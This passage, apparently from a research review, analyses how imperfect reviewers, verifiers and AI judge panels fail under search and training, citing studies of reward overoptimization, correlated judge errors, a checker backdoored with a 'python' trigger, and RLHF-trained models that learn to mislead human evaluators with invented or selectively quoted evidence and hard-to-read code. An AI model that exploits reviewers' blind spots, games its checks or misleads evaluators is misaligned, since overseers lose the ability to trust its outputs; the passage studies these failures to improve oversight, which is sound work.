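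How often a model's wrong answers pass seems to depend more on its ability at the task than on its size. On the logic puzzles in Xu and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B did worse than Qwen3-4B, and its wrong answers also passed less often (44% vs. 65%). On TACO, the larger model did better, and its wrong programs passed more often (17.5% vs. 12.1%). On the other two sets of programming problems, the two models' rates differed by about a percentage point or less. Specialization matters too. Wang and colleagues found that flawed solutions made up a smaller share of the correct answers from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters than of those from a general model with 70 billion.

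Planted errors can give a misleading value of f. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a check can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones a particular generator tends to make.

### Training against the reviewer

Resampling does not change the planner, so the mix of bad plans it produces stays the same. Training the planner on the reviewer's verdicts changes that mix, so f can rise even with the same reviewer and the same tasks.

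In the earlier table of 1,000 plans, reviewers approved 90% of the good plans, about 20% of those with a noticeable flaw, and both plans with a flaw that they always miss. Suppose that in each round of training the planner learns to produce each kind of plan in the same proportion as among the approved plans. Each round then multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

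| Training rounds | Share of plans that are bad | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 96% |
| 20 | 2.7% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Training appears to work very well for the first few rounds. Then plans with the flaw that reviewers always miss slowly displace good plans, because they pass every time while good plans pass only 90% of the time. If reviewers approved every good plan, this flaw would never appear in more than 0.3% of plans. When reviewers wrongly reject good plans, a resampling planner needs extra attempts, but in training those rejections also let the undetectable flaw spread.

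Real training is less tidy, but experiments have produced similar takeovers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checks in reinforcement learning. In one of them, Egashira and colleagues built triggers for false approval into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the trigger was the word "python", the trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it didn't earn enough reward. The damage depended on how much reward a trigger earned and how often the model produced it at the start of training.

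*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a more natural kind of leniency. Models had to cite the features of a request that explained why an access-control rule allowed or blocked it. The rules covered only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered and score every explanation correctly. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several faulty versions of this score.

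One lenient version of the score checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it never penalized irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything. In one case it cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. By the end of training, the lenient score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.871 on average. A second lenient version, built differently, also led the model to cite irrelevant features.

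Arunkumar and colleagues report that lenient errors did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3), after adjusting for how often each check ranked a worse explanation above a better one and how often it gave the model anything to learn from. Without the adjustment, the difference is much less clear. Two runs with the lenient check ended with true scores of 0.667 and 0.639, compared with 0.678 and 0.648 for a check that misread each feature 15% of the time. That check counts as strict because it scored explanations too low on average. The lenient check also did much less damage in a second implementation, between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten runs compared with about 0.22 originally, and the researchers could not find out why. They trained no model with more than 4 billion parameters.

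Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether random false approvals or random false rejections do more harm. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, whom Arunkumar and colleagues cite, found false rejections more damaging on school mathematics. *Rate or Fate?* found the reverse on programming problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the score was 14.6 when the check's errors were mostly approvals of wrong programs, 16.0 when they were mostly rejections of correct ones, and 20.8 with a clean check.

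If approvals are much less reliable than rejections, training can ignore the approvals. Xu and colleagues trained models to avoid outputs that failed a check but did not reward those that passed. On average across five benchmarks, this raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%. Ordinary training on both verdicts raised it to 48.9%.

### Why training often tolerates a faulty check

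Many models learn well from checks that make frequent mistakes. If errors are random, a good output earns an average reward of τ and a bad one earns f, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 under a perfect check to τ − f. As long as this difference stays positive, training still improves the model, but more slowly. When plans are resampled until they pass, a reviewer with τ = 90% and f = 10% and one with τ = 45% and f = 5% approve the same share of bad plans, but the second gives half as strong a training signal.

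Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by training Qwen3 8B on Python problems with deliberately corrupted test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the results for every attempt at a problem. At rates of up to 20%, the model's average reward on new problems stayed within one percentage point of clean training, and at 30% it stayed within about two. The uncertainty is larger than those differences, and at 20% the data are consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points. Corrupting individual attempts or test results independently did more harm, lowering the best reward by about 4 to 5 points at a rate of only 10%.

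Full reversal does less harm because the ranking of the attempts at each question is either preserved or exactly inverted. At a reversal rate of 20%, the average training signal points the same way as the clean one and is 60% as strong. Models differ in how much reversal they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model trained with 40% of questions reversed still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after clean training, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

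Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so the model had no consistent mistake to exploit. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869, close to clean training, which peaked at 0.900 and ended at 0.884. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true reward rose from 0.487 to 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of correct results, but more of the weaker judge's approvals were wrong.

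The weak-judge run has the same shape as the overoptimization curves, but it is a single run, and Plesner and colleagues did not identify what, if anything, the model was exploiting. Lenient checks don't always cause a decline. Gupta and Joshi list a case where leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. An error rate measured before training therefore can't distinguish a reviewer that makes random errors from one with a blind spot that the planner will learn to exploit.

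## Adding reviewers whose mistakes overlap

A second reviewer may reject a bad plan that fools the first, if the second doesn't make the same mistake. If three reviewers each approved 10% of bad plans and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve only one bad plan in a thousand. But a plan that fools one reviewer often fools others too, and a planner that searches for approval selects for such plans.

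### When one plan fools every reviewer

In this section, q is a bad plan's chance of fooling a randomly chosen reviewer, whereas in the earlier ceilings it was the share of plans with hidden flaws. If k reviewers judge the plan separately, they all approve it with probability q^k. A single reviewer's false-approval rate is the average of q over all bad plans, and the rate for k unanimous reviewers is the average of q^k. If q varies across bad plans, the unanimous rate is higher than the single-reviewer rate raised to the power k, which is what it would be if the reviewers' mistakes were independent.

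Suppose q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and gives a correlation of 1/(a + b + 1) between two reviewers' errors. With Beta(0.1, 0.9), each reviewer approves 10% of bad plans and the correlation is 0.5. About 78% of bad plans then have a q below 0.1, while about 8% would fool more than half of all reviewers. The chance that three reviewers all approve a bad plan is

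E[q³] = (0.1/1) · (1.1/2) · (2.1/3) = 0.0385

or 3.85%, compared with 0.1% under independence. The three factors are the chances that the first, second and third reviewers approve, given that everyone before them did: 10%, 55% and 70%. By the same pattern, a tenth reviewer approves 91% of the bad plans that the first nine all approved. If approval has to be unanimous, the second reviewer removes 45% of the remaining false approvals and the tenth removes only 9%.

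Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) applied this model to language models that judge which of two responses is better in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They asked the same judge several times and took the majority verdict. Forecasts that assumed independent mistakes missed the majority's accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one dataset and 9.3 on another. The beta model cut these forecast errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points, although it used correlations estimated from the same votes. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, so repeated calls improved accuracy only slightly. Five calls to the smallest judge raised its accuracy on one dataset from 46.3% to 48.2%.

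Researchers often report only the correlation between pairs of reviewers, which doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. If three reviewers each approve 10% of bad plans and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, all three could approve anywhere from 1% to 5.5% of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and tests 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. Chen also fitted a common statistical model of correlated errors, used for instance in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), in which a single normally distributed factor affects all the language models. The fitted model predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because 5.2% is only 17 problems.

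Results from small panels are also a poor guide to a large panel's false approval rate. Suppose testers know only that one, two and three reviewers unanimously approve 10%, 5.5% and 3.85% of bad plans, respectively. The rate for ten reviewers could be from 0.3% to 2.9%, depending on how q is distributed.

### Selection favours plans that fool everyone

When a planner searches for approval, the bad plans it submits tend to have higher values of q. Requiring approval from k reviewers multiplies the share of bad plans at each q by q^k, then rescales the shares to sum to 1, which turns Beta(0.1, 0.9) into Beta(0.1 + k, 0.9). If the planner resamples until three reviewers approve, the bad plans that get through have an average q of 77.5%, so a fourth reviewer would approve 77.5% of them, compared with 10% of ordinary bad plans.

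A planner does more damage if it can rank plans by their chance of approval, q. Suppose it draws n bad plans and submits the one with the highest q.

| Bad plans drawn | One reviewer approves | Three reviewers all approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.85% |
| 10 | 54% | 29% |
| 100 | 93% | 82% |

If every bad plan had a q of exactly 10%, the planner would have nothing to select on, and the unanimous rate would stay at 0.1% for any n. A forecaster who measured the correlation correctly, but only on random plans, would predict 3.85%, which is too low by a factor of more than 20 at n = 100.

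The correlation between reviewers can fall during selection. Among bad plans that three reviewers have approved, the correlation between two more reviewers is only 0.2, because nearly all of these plans have a high q. A low correlation on selected plans is therefore not reassuring.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, produced a related effect with ten AI judges by keeping their votes fixed and reversing the reference answers on comparisons where judges prone to one bias had supported the losing response. With 20% of the answers reversed, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, yet 21% of the decisions backed by at least three quarters of the judges were wrong.

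A little direct evidence suggests that judges share their most confident errors more than their other errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a model called Jev Noul made when grading medical answers. Three language models repeated its errors in 56% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if the models erred independently. For the 12 errors Jev Noul was most confident about, they did so in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10. Only six of those 12 were false approvals, the errors that matter most here, so the sample is small.

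### Rules for combining reviews

When reviewers only approve or reject, the usual rules are majority and unanimity. The next table draws a bad plan's chance of approval from Beta(0.1, 0.9) and assumes that a good plan's chance follows the mirror image, Beta(0.9, 0.1). The planner submits random plans, 60% of which are good.

| Rule | Bad plans approved | Same, if errors were independent | Good plans approved | Bad share of approved plans |
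|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 90% | 6.9% |
| Majority of 3 | 8.8% | 2.8% | 91% | 6.0% |
| Majority of 9 | 8.1% | 0.09% | 92% | 5.6% |
| All of 3 | 3.9% | 0.1% | 83% | 3.0% |
| All of 9 | 1.4% | 1 in a billion | 75% | 1.3% |

A majority vote helps very little, because a large panel approves almost any plan that fools more than half of all reviewers. In this example, the majority approves at least 7.7% of bad plans, however many reviewers vote. Requiring a unanimous vote prevents many more false approvals but also rejects more good plans.

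Even requiring unanimous approval eventually stops helping if all reviewers miss the same flaw. In the original example of 1,000 plans, two had a flaw that reviewers always miss. If reviewers' other mistakes are independent, each extra reviewer filters the plans as a round of training did, so the share of approved plans that are bad falls until the fifth reviewer and then rises.

When reviewers give scores, the planner can also maximize the mean score, the lowest score (the worst-case rule), or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between reviewers' scores. The worst-case rule is the scored version of unanimity, since the lowest score clears a threshold only when every score does.

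Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what averaging can remove. Suppose each of k reviewers gives a score equal to true quality plus an error c that all reviewers share and an error u of the reviewer's own. If these errors are independent of each other, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected variance between reviewers = Var(u) · (k−1)/k

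Averaging shrinks the reviewers' individual errors but not their shared error, c. The variance between reviewers doesn't depend on c, so a variance penalty can't detect a flaw that raises every score equally. Using the lowest score doesn't help either, because that score also includes c. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can identify the shared error from the scores alone without further assumptions. The scores would be the same if the plan really were better by c and the shared error were zero.

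They also bound the effect of search. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the mean score of the best of n candidates overstates true quality by at most

√(2v · log n)

on average, where v is the variance of the mean score's error and reviewers have no constant bias. When reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of reviewers only halves v. The bound for a million candidates and an unlimited panel is then the same as for a thousand candidates and a single reviewer.

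In an experiment with five judges and 32 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem, the rule for combining the judges' scores made no significant difference. The mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 10.8% for both the worst-case and variance-penalized rules. Using all five judges instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The test had little power to separate the rules because only 3% of the candidate answers were correct.

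### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first studied these rules on ensembles of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data from the same pretrained model. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

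With best-of-n and up to 12,500 candidates, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. For proxies with 44 million parameters, all three rules raised the final gold reward above the average for single proxies, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also lowered performance.

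In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

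The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more about outputs selected for a high score. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the selecting model were more likely to overrate its choices. For best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the base policy's summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed did, and 90% when an ensemble that varied the pretraining seed did.

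Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every ensemble member shared. The policy trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led the policy to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show too little uncertainty far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

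Eisenstein and colleagues also measured more overoptimization when the gold score came from a language model that had not been trained on the ensemble's preference data. An audit by people with the same background as the reviewers could similarly miss errors that the reviewers share.

Much of the later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output layers on one shared network performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other approaches, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models. But members that share a network also share its pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that diversity in pretraining helped most.

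Using models from different developers did not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average score from four evaluators from four different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on school mathematics rose at first and then fell, while the average score kept rising.

### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

Recent studies of AI judges often convert correlation into a number of effective votes:

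effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If ρ stays the same as the panel grows, the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the reference. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge's was 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

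Of the better voting rules that Kohli tried, the best stable one closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar limit with 15 models. Their majority vote was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

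Choosing judges from different developers is not enough to make their errors independent. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from two developers. Errors may also be more correlated among stronger judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91% to 93% accurate on 400 comparisons. Five much weaker open models had a correlation of 0.20. A forecast that lowers the false-approval rate as reviewers improve may therefore also need to raise the correlation between their errors.

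Adding weaker judges can reduce the overlap without improving the verdict. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five weaker ones, which raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better than those three. The number of effective votes measures how much the average error rate varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict a majority vote's accuracy.

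### When extra votes make approvals less reliable

More votes can also lower the ceiling on success that a planner reaches by resampling until a plan passes. Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let T_k be the chance that the majority of k calls approves a good plan and F_k the chance that it approves a bad one. For a given share of good plans, the ceiling depends only on the ratio of these two rates, so k calls give a lower ceiling than one call if and only if

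F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

Voting does harm when it increases false approvals by a larger factor than correct approvals, so a rise in false approvals alone doesn't show harm. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of plans are good. Among the bad plans, 60% have a 75% chance of approval per call, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single call approves 47% of bad plans, and a majority vote over very many calls approves 60%. If 90% of good plans always pass and the rest never do, voting doesn't change their approval rate, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if every good plan has a 60% chance of approval per call, voting raises their approval rate from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

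Iyengar tested the condition on public data in which eight language models had judged answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Each call went to one of the eight at random. On the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the judges shared fewer of their errors.

| From one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
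|---|---|---|
| Approval of wrong answers multiplied by | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Approval of correct answers multiplied by | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Tasks whose ceiling moved | 61% fell | 86% rose |
| Average ceiling | Almost unchanged, at about 72% | Rose from 57% to 64% |

The harm on MATH-500 was common but small. With 4 to 64 candidates, nine calls changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, they added 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 with 64. Whether the same judges are worth adding can depend on the kind of task, so testers need labelled plans for their own kind of task to find out.

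When every reviewer must approve a plan, adding a reviewer lowers the bad share of approved plans if, among the plans everyone else approved, the new reviewer rejects a larger share of the bad ones than of the good ones. A reviewer with a mediocre overall record can do this by noticing flaws that the others miss, while an excellent reviewer who notices the same flaws as everyone else may not.

### What carries over to panels of people

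The mathematics of q applies to people as well as models, but the correlations may differ. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. This probably overstates how independent people's errors are, because the reference answers were the majority views of the same annotators. A mistake that most of them made would count as correct, so the estimate leaves out the errors most likely to fool a whole human panel.

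Shared training is the closest parallel to a shared pretraining seed. Engineers who learned from the same textbooks and worked on the same projects may all overlook the same kind of flaw. How an organization picks reviewers can add to the overlap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8 because they read an ambiguous part of the marking rules differently. The paper notes that choosing AI judges that agree with the panel's average would exclude any judge that read the rules like the examiner who gave the 1. Hiring people who usually agree with the current reviewers could have the same effect.

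Reviewers' mistakes may also overlap because they all rely on the planner's own description of its plan. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small language models as judges of factual claims, with and without trusted references. Without references, the models unanimously accepted claims with an altered number 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and claims with an altered name 18 times as often. Sending only disputed claims for further checks would have missed all of these unanimous errors. When given a trusted reference for each claim, the models never unanimously accepted a false one. This was a best case, because the references were known to be correct and relevant.

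Discussion among reviewers could help or hurt. In the Beta(0.1, 0.9) example, suppose any of three reviewers who spots a flaw can convince the other two. The panel then approves a bad plan only when all three miss the flaw, which happens 3.85% of the time. If the majority always prevails, the rate is 8.8%, and if everyone defers to one senior colleague, it is 10%. Agreement after a meeting is weaker evidence than three matching verdicts written beforehand, because it may reflect only one person's judgment.

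None of these studies measured how often several people approve the same bad plan after a planner has searched for plans likely to pass. The earlier method of labelling top-ranked plans would measure this if several people judged each bad plan separately before discussing it. The method requires no assumption about the distribution of q or the correlation between reviewers.

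## Putting human reviewers in place of the reward model

A forecast about plan review depends on how search affects people's judgment, but most of the curves so far come from models judging models. In several studies, people judged outputs that were selected for a high score or came from a model trained to get one. None of these studies measured people's false-approval rate at several amounts of search with the rest of the setup held fixed.

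### Two gaps

Suppose a reward model predicts the share of reviewers who would approve a plan. Let r be its prediction, h the actual share, and t the truth, which is 1 for a good plan and 0 for a bad one. Then

r − t = (r − h) + (h − t)

The difference r − h is the model–human gap, and h − t is the human–truth gap. The 2022 curves measure only the model–human gap, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. One of their examples of the human–truth gap is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

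When the reward model overrates bad plans, more search leads to more rejections if reviewers can see that the plans are bad, and to more false approvals if reviewers overrate them too. If gold reward stands in for human judgment, a falling gold-reward curve therefore predicts more rejections, not more false approvals. The same search can exploit both the reward model's errors and the reviewers', because a reward model trained on people's verdicts also learns some of their mistakes.

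### People's preferences under heavier search

Overoptimization also appears when people judge the outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using the same early reward model but KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with those the posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until labelers tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

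Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 candidates. Summary quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected candidates by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than when they used a reward model. At the same average reward, labelers found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the base policy. This supports the later finding that proxy reward is a better scale than KL divergence for comparing the two methods.

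A metric that agrees with people on ordinary outputs can stop agreeing with them on optimized ones. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but its agreement was only about chance level (50%) for summaries from the policy trained on human feedback.

These experiments provide little information about the gap between human judgment and the truth. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, but a shared mistake would count as agreement. The task was also easy to check, since a labeler could read the whole post. Even so, in one difficult comparison, four of seven labelers preferred a summary with an unsupported claim to an accurate one that missed the point of the post.

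Checking is harder when an answer draws on outside sources. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one a reward model ranked highest. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. Sixty-four candidates correspond to only 3.2 nats, so this result is little evidence about heavy search.

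It also doesn't show that more of the selected answers were true. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether their system made up fewer facts than GPT-3, because labelers struggled to spot subtle fabrications. They warn that their method rewards a model for choosing references that labelers will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence. They did have people check whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions were true, but the three systems they tested differed in both model size and number of candidates, so the results can't isolate the effect of search.

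Both studies asked people which of two outputs was better. A reviewer who approves or rejects a single plan has a different task, because the better of two plans may still be bad.

### Advisers selected for persuasiveness

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring false approvals. The study used questions about short stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. In the "consultancy" setup, a language model that could read the story argued for an answer the researchers assigned, which was wrong half the time. A judge who couldn't read the story then chose an answer. To make the consultant more persuasive, the researchers sampled several versions of each argument and had another model pick the most convincing one.

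The researchers assigned the answers, so the share of wrong ones, b(n) in the earlier notation, stayed at one half at every n, and any change in accuracy came from the judge's response to the arguments. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell as n increased, because search helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for correct answers, which left more room to improve arguments for wrong ones. But when two copies of a model debated each other, more persuasive debaters led the judge to the right answer more often.

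The main test with people used only n = 16. The 21 judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% with a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and answers. The 22% error rate with a consultant is the average of how often judges accepted a wrong answer and how often they rejected a right one. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer caused most of the errors, so the false-approval rate must have been between 22% and 44%. In 74% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

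Khan and colleagues also ran pilot tests with people at other values of n. The results don't form a curve, because the questions changed every time, and the model, prompts or word limits often changed too. The curve for GPT-4-Turbo may not apply to people. AI judges gave two weaker models very different persuasiveness ratings, −60 and 79, but the two models produced very similar results with human judges.

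More recent studies with people have measured persuasion in other ways. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured shifts in political attitudes, which have no right answer and so can't provide a false-approval rate. It estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would shift people's attitudes by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition tested. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate, but the inaccuracies may not have caused the persuasion. These AIs also made about four times as many checkable claims as average, and after controlling for the number of claims, the study found no evidence that inaccurate ones made an AI more persuasive.

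*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people and language models that argued for true or false claims. Flattery and misleading statements were each associated with success, even after controlling for other features of the conversation. Raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature, so a tester's labels of which plans are misleading may be unreliable.

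*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward model of people's preferences. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. On one benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements also became more frequent.

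*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) has most of the design a human experiment would need, but its judges are language models. It applied best-of-16 selection to programs and used unit tests to measure correctness. Selection made an 8-billion-parameter judge overrate the chosen programs by 0.38, and a 1.7-billion-parameter judge by 0.59. Changing one word in the instructions turned some judges from much too strict to much too lenient on the same programs.

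### False approvals before and after training

The most direct evidence about human reviewers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It measured how often people approved a model's wrong outputs before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known answers.

One task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO against either a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, or a general one, trained on users' preferences between chatbot answers. They recruited 35 evaluators, including teachers, writers and editors, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer.

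The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. People in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two easiest tests. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to review each program and could run their own tests.

The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset without knowing which model had produced them. An output counted as approved if the evaluator gave it more than a 50% chance of being correct.

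| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-approval rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increases. Judging from the sampling method, each rate is based on roughly 100 questions.

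The other columns help to show whether the evaluators simply became more lenient. Approving another wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving another correct one raises approval and lowers the error rate. If the share of correct outputs, c, stays the same, then

change in approval of correct outputs = (change in approval − change in error) / 2c

On APPS, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so almost all the additional approvals were of wrong programs. If c was about one half on QuALITY, approval of correct answers rose by about 2 points with the general reward and fell by about 10 with the task-specific reward. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, their approval of correct outputs would have risen much more.

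Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few careless evaluators could explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY answers both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and made better use of invented or selectively quoted evidence. Its wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One program passed four evaluator-written tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

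In another control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness. Its accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the imperfect rewards.

### The dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code. On QuALITY, the training program cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward a convincing argument but not check whether it was right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

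They then gave the story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward also rose, no longer at the expense of accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs doesn't support that. In that run, they kept the newer model and the other changes but shortened the stories and again hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but the original model or prompt must have contributed to the decline in accuracy.

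They repeated only one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. On APPS, they found that the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

The original researchers defend the missing information as part of the design. They argue that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment also had no access to the story. They add that popular training software often truncates text, and that developers with less computing power than the largest companies may face the same problem. They still consider the deception unintended, though they accept that the line between intended and unintended deception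 is debatable.

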